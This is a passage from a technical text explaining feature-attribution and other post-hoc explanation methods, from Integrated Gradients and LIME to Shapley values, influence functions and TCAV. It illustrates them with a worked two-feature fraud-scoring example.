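The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). The attributions always sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change.

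In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking it. The fraud model shows why. With 20 points each sign gets 0.45, and the total of 0.9 is 10% too low. With 100 points the total is 0.98. (Both figures count the kink where the signs add up to exactly 1 as flat.)

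One of their applications revealed a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. If the path raises the new-device sign from 0 to 1 before raising the address sign, the new-device sign gets all the credit, because the score has already reached 1 when the address sign starts to change. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the address sign. Both splits add up to 1, as does a split of 0.5 and 0.5.

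Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight-line path because it gives equal credit to two features that play the same role and have the same values, and claimed that no other path always does so. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of conditions, each of which uniquely identifies the method within a class of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey think this strengthens the case for Integrated Gradients but does not free it from assumptions, since each proof begins by restricting the kinds of method considered.

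### How the baseline changes the map

The same transaction gets different scores from different baselines.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | New device | Wrong address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these rows are correct. The first compares the transaction with one that has no warning signs. The last compares it with one from a new device to a correct address, which already scores 1, so there is no difference in score to divide. If most of the company's customers had just bought new phones, (1, 0) might be a sensible baseline, but the map would be blank again.

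Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition. The integrated gradients formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. If the image shows a black ball on a white background, a black baseline gives every pixel in the ball a score of zero, so the ball appears dark on the saliency map. With a white baseline, the ball can receive nonzero scores, but the background appears dark.

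A good baseline should have a score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also want it to carry no signal, like a black image or an image of pure noise. Their reason is that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image whose "elephant" score is zero. With that image as the baseline, the map for an elephant could contain traces of the microscope.

Sarpong and Commey list other candidate baselines and their drawbacks. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average of all training images is nearly plain grey and is itself untypical. A heavily blurred copy of the picture keeps its broad colours. Expected Gradients uses many training examples as baselines and averages the results. The choice of path also matters. The straight line from a black image passes through dimmed pictures that may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's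 gradients there may mean little. Guided Integrated Gradients bends the path to avoid uninformative regions. It keeps completeness but may no longer treat matching features equally.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT divide up a fixed total in a single backward pass, without following a path. In LRP that total is the prediction itself, which the method calls relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. In the basic rule, as Sarpong and Commey give it, unit i receives

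Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1. They receive 1.5 and 0.5, so the relevance is conserved.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 and the relevance to be divided between them is 2, they receive 60 and −58. A common fix adds a small constant to the denominator. Adding 0.1 changes the shares to 30 and −29, but they now add up to 1, so half of the relevance is lost.

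Shrikumar and colleagues report that without such fixes the original LRP rules match gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. LRP would therefore not correct the fraud map. At (1, 1) the hidden unit h is 0, and the score of 1 comes entirely from the constant in 1 − h. If the constant counts as a contributor, all the relevance is assigned to it, leaving none for the warning signs.

DeepLIFT, their own method, divides the difference between the prediction and the prediction at a baseline, which they call the reference. In place of a slope it uses a ratio: the change in a unit's output since the baseline, divided by the change in its input. With baseline (0, 0), the steps for the fraud network are:

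1. The quantity inside the hidden unit, 1 − x1 − x2, falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2.
2. The unit's output h falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the ratio is 0.5.
3. The score is 1 − h, which multiplies the ratio by −1. Each sign enters the hidden unit with a weight of −1, which multiplies it by −1 again.
4. Each sign changed by 1, so each gets 0.5.

This agrees with Integrated Gradients, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that compute the same function in different ways:

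- max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the features 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks, while the ratio rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first but 2 and −1 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect because an attribution should not depend on implementation details. The objection is convincing if the explanation is meant to describe the model's behavior, but different scores may be appropriate if it is meant to describe the steps of the computation, since these differ between the two networks.

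Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the ratio rule. For a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller one, although both matter. Integrated Gradients does the same when the inputs are 1 and 3. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately so that the larger input also gets credit.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse maps

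Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer to decide how much each feature map counts for a class. The calculation has two steps:

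αₖ = average of ∂(class score)/∂Aₖ over all cells of feature map Aₖ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. A cell where they have the values 3 and 1 gets 6 − 1 = 5. A cell where they have the values 1 and 4 gets 2 − 4 = −2. The final step replaces this negative value with 0, so the heat map shows only evidence for the class.

An earlier method, class activation mapping, required a particular arrangement of final layers, so developers often had to alter and retrain a network to use it. Grad-CAM works on many kinds of convolutional network without these changes. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), people usually choose the last convolutional layer because they expect it to best balance meaningful patterns and spatial detail.

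Grad-CAM maps are coarse. If the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells and the image is 224 pixels square, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The software then stretches the grid over the image, and Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, attributes the poor resolution of such maps to this interpolation. The smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture are therefore a poor guide to exact boundaries. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the coarse map by a guided backpropagation map, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that it then discards negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

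### Text and vision-language models

Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. But a language model first turns each word or word fragment, called a token, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gradient methods can compute a score for each number. They then combine these into one score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. It doesn't correspond to a real word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

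They applied this to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" pushed it towards a number, as expected. The name "Charles" pushed it towards yes or no, an accidental pattern that the researchers could spot in the scores. In a translation system, the German "und" drew mostly on the English "and". This system was so nonlinear that the path needed 100 to 1,000 points.

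A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, so one answer can need dozens of maps. This requires a lot of computation for vision-language models, which take in an image and text and reply in words. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid the backward pass. They split each generated token's score into the amounts that earlier tokens, including those representing image patches, contributed directly through the model's attention layers. The image patches' contributions form the map. A second calculation traces the image's influence through the model's written reasoning to its final answer.

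Gong and colleagues compared their maps with those from older methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. They deleted the 30% of pixels that each method rated highest and measured the probability the model still assigned to its original caption, on a scale where an intact image scores 100 and a blank one 0. A lower score means the deleted pixels mattered more. The score was 78 for Grad-CAM, 53 for a version of LRP adapted to attention and 50 for their own method. They admit that counting only direct contributions may make their maps less faithful than those from some slower methods.

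They also used the maps in training, by rewarding the model when more of the saliency fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant objects. A better match could mean that the model has started to rely on those objects, or that only the direct contributions changed while indirect influences on the answer did not. The boxes record what people think should matter, so the reward measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

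*AnswerMap* (2026) compares its own method with others, including one that combines gradients with attention weights across layers. It took questions about text in photographs that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, then greyed out the eighth of the image that each map ranked highest. The answer changed in 37% of cases for the gradient method, 19% for the best attention layer and 8% for a random region. It changed in 49% for occlusion and 53% for AnswerMap's method, which shows the model one strip of the image at a time and asks whether the object is there. Gradients evidently carry useful information in these models, but the two methods that needed only the model's outputs found more of what the answers depended on.

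### Where, but not how

Even a correct map doesn't show how the model combines the highlighted features. Suppose the payment company had used a different model, x1 · x2, in which both warning signs must be present. For the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Sarpong and Commey calculate that Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. The fraud model gets the same map, although either sign alone is enough for its maximum score. Correcting the delivery address would lower the product model's score from 1 to 0 but leave the fraud model's score unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the network's logic.

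Rudin illustrates the same gap with one photograph of a dog. A heat map of the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as one for the absurd label "transverse flute". Rudin objects to the habit of publishing maps only for the correct class, because a reader who saw only the husky map might be reassured that it highlights the dog. She adds that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so they may look sensible even for a model that is always wrong.

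One photograph cannot show how common the problem is, and methods differ in how well they separate classes. Smilkov and colleagues took images with two recognisable objects, made a map for each object's class and subtracted one map from the other. Judged by eye, SmoothGrad separated the objects best and guided backpropagation worst. But even a map that highlighted only the husky in a picture of a husky and a flute would not show whether the network had responded to the shape of the dog's ears or the colour of its fur.

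## Scoring inputs by removing them or fitting a local model

Gradient methods rely on slight changes to the input. Another family of methods makes larger changes by removing part of the input, then runs the model again and compares the outputs. Most of these methods are model-agnostic, and their scores can also be shown as heat maps.

### Occlusion and RISE

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability for that breed dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the classifier chose "tennis ball" instead. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional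 layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so part of a picture can evidently activate a network strongly without much effect on its output.

A feature's occlusion score is the drop in the output when that feature alone is missing:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

Removing the new-device sign from the transaction (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), which still scores 1, so the sign gets 1 − 1 = 0. The address sign also gets 0, because each sign is redundant while the other is present and occlusion never removes both at once.

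Unlike Integrated Gradients, occlusion distinguishes the fraud model from the product model x1 · x2. In the product model, removing either sign lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each sign gets 1. Both models' outputs rise by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the occlusion scores add up to 2 in the product model and 0 in the fraud model, so they are not shares of the prediction.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of regions. A pixel's score is the model's average output over all the masked images that keep that pixel:

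RISEᵢ = average of f(masked x), over masks that keep i

Suppose each mask keeps each fraud sign with probability one half. A transaction that keeps the new-device sign scores 1 whether or not the address sign is kept, so the new-device sign's RISE score is 1. A third feature that the model ignored would get 0.75, the average score over all four combinations of the two signs. RISE scores are therefore informative only relative to each other.

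Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a small random grid, enlarging it with soft edges and shifting it by a random amount. They do not mask pixels independently, because small scattered changes can make a network's output vary erratically and the number of possible masks would be enormous. In one example, a standard network, ResNet50, detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep.

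### Fitting a straight line with LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each part has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent.
2. Make altered copies by switching off random parts. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off superpixel turns grey.
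3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. Closer copies count for more.
5. Fit a linear formula g with at most K parts. A form of regression known as the lasso selects the parts, and least squares sets their coefficients.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error,

Σ weight(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

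where the sum runs over the copies z. The coefficients are the scores.

For the fraud transaction, the copies are the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Weighting them equally gives the straight-line formula from earlier, 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, so each sign gets a score of 0.5.

We can now weight the copies by their closeness to the original. Each missing sign adds 1 to D², so a width of about 0.85 divides a copy's weight by four for every sign it lacks. The weights are then 16 for (1, 1), 4 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 for (0, 0). When the new-device sign is present, the score is always 1. When it is absent, the score is 1 with weight 4 and 0 with weight 1, so the weighted average is 0.8. The sign's coefficient is the difference, 0.2. The full formula is 0.64 + 0.2·x1 + 0.2·x2.

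A narrower width pushes the coefficients towards 0, which is the occlusion score. If presence outweighs absence by 99 to 1, each sign gets a coefficient of 0.01. The model itself doesn't change, so anyone told that a sign "contributed 0.2" also needs to know the width.

LIME can still reveal faults that a test score doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. The explanation for one message highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to use words from message headers, which would not predict the class outside this dataset.

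"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of superpixels can express that, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model is strongly curved even near the input, there may be no linear formula that fits it. The paper suggests measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the fraud example, this would warn the user that the equal-weight formula is wrong by 0.25 at every corner.

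LIME also introduces randomness when it samples only some of the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME explanations involves sources of uncertainty that people should not overlook.

### Shapley values

Occlusion gives both fraud signs a score of 0 because it always removes one sign while the other is present. Shapley values also include what a sign adds when the other is absent. They come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are features and the payoff is the prediction.

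Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i, out of d features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is what i adds to S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a feature adds on arrival.

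If (0, 0) represents absence, the fraud transaction's two signs can be added in two orders. In either order, the first sign raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each sign comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5.

Four conditions, or axioms, determine this formula uniquely once v is fixed:

- The scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is completeness.
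- Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal scores.
- A feature that never adds anything gets 0.
- If v is the sum of two other functions, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof of uniqueness, which breaks v into all-or-nothing games. Each game has the value 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. The first three conditions force an equal split within the group and nothing for anyone else. For the fraud transaction, v is the game "new device" plus the game "wrong address" minus the game "both". The first two games give the signs 1 each, and subtracting the third takes 0.5 from each. The fourth condition justifies the adding and subtracting, so each sign must get 0.5.

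Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected this result to LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They observed that all three methods express a prediction as a constant plus one score for each feature present. Among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. The constant and scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get 0, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these properties. In the weighted fraud fit, 0.64 + 0.2 + 0.2 gives 1.04 instead of 1. Lundberg and Lee named their own version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

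The main practical difficulty is computation time, because an exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets of features, which is about a million sets for 20 features and a billion for 30. Sampling random orders and averaging what each feature adds gives an estimate with less computation, but halving the error takes about four times as many orders. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to get exact values much faster.

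KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model by changing LIME's weights. A copy with k of the d features present gets the weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, k) · k · (d − k) )

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With four features, a copy with one or three present gets 0.25, while a copy with two gets 0.125. LIME favours copies close to the original, whereas this weighting treats nearly empty and nearly complete copies alike. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, so the formula must match the model exactly in those two cases.

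For the fraud transaction, the constant must therefore be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 1. The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each be fitted best by a coefficient of 1, so the closest fit with that sum is 0.5 each. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the copies gives the exact Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the copies, so its scores are estimates.

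### What it means to remove a feature

Most models need a value for every input, so an explanation method can't just leave one out. The fraud model, for example, can't score a transaction whose address sign is blank. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that depend on removal, and they differ widely in how they replace the missing input. Some use zeros or grey pixels. Others blur part of the image, which leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, or use a generative model to fill in plausible content. A few train a separate model for every set of features, but the resulting scores describe many models rather than the one in use.

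For tables of data, the main choice is between two kinds of average:

- *Reference distribution:* v(S) = average of f(x_S, R), where R holds values for the absent features taken from other cases, whatever x_S is.
- *Conditional:* v(S) = average of f(X) over cases X that match x on the features in S.

The two definitions give different results if we change the fraud example slightly. Suppose the company switches to a model that uses only the new-device sign, f = x1, and that in its records one transaction in five has both signs and the rest have neither. When nothing is known about a transaction, the average score is 0.2 under both definitions.

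Now suppose we know only that the address sign is present. The reference distribution draws the new-device value from all the records, so the average stays at 0.2. The address sign adds nothing and gets 0, while the new-device sign gets 0.8. The conditional average instead uses only records with a wrong address, all of which also have a new device, so it rises to 1. Whichever sign is added first then adds 0.8, so each gets 0.4, even though the model doesn't use the address sign.

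Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect with real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, and it used only three of them. Conditional Shapley values still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They also note that tiny amounts of noise can make every measurement in the data unique. Any one measurement then identifies a single patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same score. Grouping similar values helps, but there is no obvious rule for how similar they should be.

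Researchers disagree about which definition is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping a feature should count as an intervention on the model's input, so its replacement should come from the reference distribution regardless of the remaining features' values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them by treating features as independent, so Janzing and colleagues consider SHAP's theory mistaken but part of its software right. Covert and colleagues defend conditional averages as the only choice consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another definition, which uses knowledge of causal relationships and counts a feature's indirect effects through other features.

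The purpose of the explanation can determine which Shapley value to use, but the axioms cannot, because they apply only after someone has chosen v. If a customer wants to know whether correcting the address would lower the score, 0 is the useful answer, since the model ignores the address. If an analyst wants to know whether a wrong address is a clue that the score will be high, 0.4 reflects a real association. Sundararajan and Najmi warn about confusing the two in fairness work, where an auditor could wrongly conclude from a conditional Shapley value that a model uses a forbidden feature. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which definition they used.

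### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing an input can produce combinations that were absent from the training data. Suppose again that the company's records contain only transactions with both signs or neither. The original fraud model scores 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and so does the product model x1 · x2, so these records give no basis for choosing between them. Yet occlusion gives each sign 0 in the fraud model and 1 in the product model, because it tests the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where their scores differ.

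Both sets of scores correctly describe what the models do with those strange transactions, but they are a poor guide to how the models treat the transactions the company sees. Madsen and colleagues make this objection to SHAP and occlusion in general. When the replacement values are unfamiliar, the change in output may reflect how the model extrapolates rather than the feature's usual role.

Removing part of an image can itself add misleading evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may confidently classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring the rest of the image instead avoids the sharp edge but leaves some of the original information in place.

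Conditional averages largely avoid impossible combinations, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that they require an additional model of how the features are related. Errors in that model affect the scores. Madsen and colleagues instead hide random words while training their language model, so that inputs with missing words resemble those it was trained on.

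### One transaction, eight sets of scores

The table collects the results for the transaction (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline wherever a method needs one.

| Method | Score for each sign | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | How fast does the output change if this sign changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input | 0 | What is that rate multiplied by the sign's value? |
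| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | How much of the rise from 0 to 1 belongs to this sign if both grow together? |
| Occlusion | 0 | How far does the output fall if only this sign disappears? |
| RISE, keeping each sign half the time | 1 | What is the average output when this sign is kept? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | How much does this sign add on average if the signs arrive in random order? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | What is this sign's coefficient in the best linear fit to the four corners? |
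| LIME, presence weighted 4 to 1 | 0.2 | What is that coefficient if corners near (1, 1) count for more? |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values suit the company's original request to divide the score of 1 between the signs, because both guarantee the right total. A customer who can fix only the address would learn more from occlusion, which correctly indicates that fixing it alone would not help.

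The three scores of 0.5 agree partly because the example is so symmetrical. If the address sign is weaker, so that the transaction is (1, 0.5), the model still outputs 1. Integrated Gradients then gives the new-device and address signs 0.67 and 0.33, while Shapley values give them 0.75 and 0.25. Equal-weight LIME still matches the Shapley values, as it always does with two features. With three warning signs, any one of which is enough for the maximum score, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a LIME coefficient of 1/4.

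### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, worked out in detail the single procedure, mentioned earlier, that covers eight of these methods. Each method finds the linear model g that fits f best around the input x:

g* = the g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over a neighbourhood of x

The neighbourhood determines which altered inputs count. The loss depends on whether the method requires g to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

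| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | x plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | x plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | x scaled by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | x scaled by a number that approaches 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | x with random features off, close copies favoured | Outputs |
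| KernelSHAP | x with random features off, Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x altered one feature at a time | Outputs |

SmoothGrad shows why this works. It averages the slopes of f at many noisy points, and that average is also the slope of the linear model that matches those slopes with the least squared error. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation are among the methods that do not fit the scheme.

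It follows that, unless f is itself linear, a linear explanation that fits one neighbourhood well will fit some other neighbourhood badly. Han and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" theorem. In the fraud model, the scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to 2, while those at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 1. Any linear formula gives both pairs the same total, so the sizes of its errors at the four corners must add up to at least 1, and at least one error must be 0.25 or more. The equal-weight LIME fit spreads the error evenly across the corners. The weighted fit is within 0.04 of the model at (1, 1) but off by 0.64 at (0, 0).

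Methods can therefore disagree about a prediction without any of them being mistaken, and it is pointless to look for the best one until someone has specified which changes to the input matter. Han and colleagues narrow the choice with a test of whether an explanation recovers the model's weights when the model is linear, as it should. For f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 at the input (4, 1), plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, 2 and 3. The other five methods return 8 and 3, the weights multiplied by the inputs. Han and colleagues therefore recommend noise-based methods for continuous features, along with versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input modified to leave out the multiplication. For features that are either on or off, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

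They have a good reason to distrust on-off methods for continuous features. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so switching the feature off seems to have no effect, although the function reaches 1 halfway between. But their test also favors sensitivity over contribution. Someone who wants to know how much each feature added to a total of 11 would find 8 and 3 more useful than 2 and 3. And if the fraud signs can take values between 0 and 1, the company following their rule would use the plain gradient, which gives a blank map for (1, 1).

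The choice of neighbourhood also affects how methods perform in tests. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. Methods did best under the kind of change they were built around. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when random noise was added.

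Even a well-chosen neighbourhood reveals little about the model outside it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we can deduce nothing about a complex decision function from a single local explanation unless we assume that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby. At (1, 1), for example, the gradient and occlusion both assign 0 to the fraud signs, as they would for a broken model that scored every transaction 1.

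## Explaining through stand-in models, examples, concepts and internal parts

Other post-hoc tools explain a model without scoring its inputs. They may build a simpler copy of the model, look for a similar transaction with a different outcome, trace a prediction back to training cases, or examine what the network computes between the input and the output.

### Global surrogates and distillation

A global surrogate is a simpler model that approximates a complex model's overall behavior. To build one, the payment company runs its network on many transactions and records the scores. It then trains a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to predict those scores instead of the true labels, and checks how often the two models agree on new transactions.

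A tree with two questions matches the network at all four corners of the fraud example. If the new-device sign is at least 0.5, the tree outputs 1. If not, it outputs 1 when the address sign is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. But the tree differs from the network at (0.4, 0.4), where the network's score is 0.8 and the tree's is 0.

Distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs, usually to save computation. These outputs carry more information than labels do, because a probability such as 0.6 shows that a case was close. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used distillation to explain a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Their tree reached at most 94.5% when trained on the true labels and 96.8% when trained on the network's outputs. The tree and the network must therefore disagree on at least 2.4% of the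 digits, and for those the tree explains a decision the network didn't make.

Even a surrogate that agrees perfectly with the original model may use different information. In the earlier variant, the model uses only the new-device sign, and the company's records contain only transactions with both signs or neither. A surrogate that uses only the address sign would match that model on every record. Anyone who took the surrogate as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that addresses matter to it and devices don't.

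### Counterfactual explanations

Bob, the refused loan applicant, wanted to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly with the nearest input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)

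where y′ is the output that the person wants. The search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

Suppose the company blocks any payment that scores 0.9 or more, and each sign is either present or absent. The only counterfactual for (1, 1) is then (0, 0), so the customer has to fix both problems. Under the product model x1 · x2, fixing either one would be enough. Integrated Gradients gave these two models identical scores, but their counterfactuals differ in how many problems the customer has to fix.

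Counterfactuals can also show what a model relies on. Wachter and colleagues trained a model to predict law students' grades. Some of its counterfactuals changed a student's recorded race as well as a test score, which means the predictions depended on race.

The main weakness of counterfactuals is that there are often many of them, and the choice of distance decides which one people see. If the fraud signs can take values between 0 and 1, the customer could lower both from 1 to 0.44, or remove one and lower the other to 0.88. Both routes reduce the total by 1.12, so they are equally long if distance is the sum of the changes, but the first is shorter in straight-line distance. Neither distance accounts for what the customer can do. For example, a person can correct an address in a minute but can't become a long-standing owner of a new phone.

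### Credit to training examples

Some errors come from the training data, and for those it helps to know which examples led to a prediction. Influence functions, which avoid the retraining that leave-one-out needs, estimate how the parameters would change without a given example z:

change in parameters if z is removed ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the estimated change in that loss.

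The arithmetic is easy to check on a model that gives every payment the same score, the share of past payments that were fraudulent. With 25 frauds among 100 past payments, the score is 0.25. If the company deletes one fraud and retrains, the score falls by 0.0076 to 24/99. With a loss of half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for a fraud is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the formula gives a fall of 0.0075. The estimate is worse for small data sets. With one fraud among four payments, the true fall is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.19.

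Large networks are harder to handle, because their loss is not a bowl with one lowest point and H has a row for every parameter. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways around this. TracIn multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test case at successive steps of training and adds up the results. TRAK transforms the problem into one with a loss that is easier to work with, then estimates a datamodel, the linear formula that predicts outputs from the choice of training examples. Data Shapley averages an example's effect over all subsets of the data, which would take 2ⁿ training runs without approximation.

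Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of its key phrases. A passage that names a person and then an achievement apparently helps a model produce the achievement from the name, but not the reverse.

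Redundancy affects these methods much as it affects occlusion. If the same fraud case appears twice in the training data, deleting either copy changes the model little because the other remains, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. TracIn can give the copies different scores because the model was trained on them at different points, so its scores depend on the order of the data as well as its content. None of these scores can be used to tell which part of an example mattered.

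### Concept vectors and probes

A radiologist may want to know whether a classifier responds to a property such as "striped" or "irregular border", which no single pixel expresses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for this purpose. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra":

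1. Collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers its units output, at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that points from "random" towards "striped" is the concept vector.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the slope of the zebra score along that direction.

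The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive slope. Because any set of pictures yields some vector, users repeat the test with random pictures in place of the striped ones and keep only results that clearly differ from the random ones.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks they had trained on photographs with the class name written across the picture. In some versions of the training set, many of these captions were wrong. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much each one depended on them. For the class "cab", the networks still did well without captions, and TCAV correctly rated the picture as more important than the caption.

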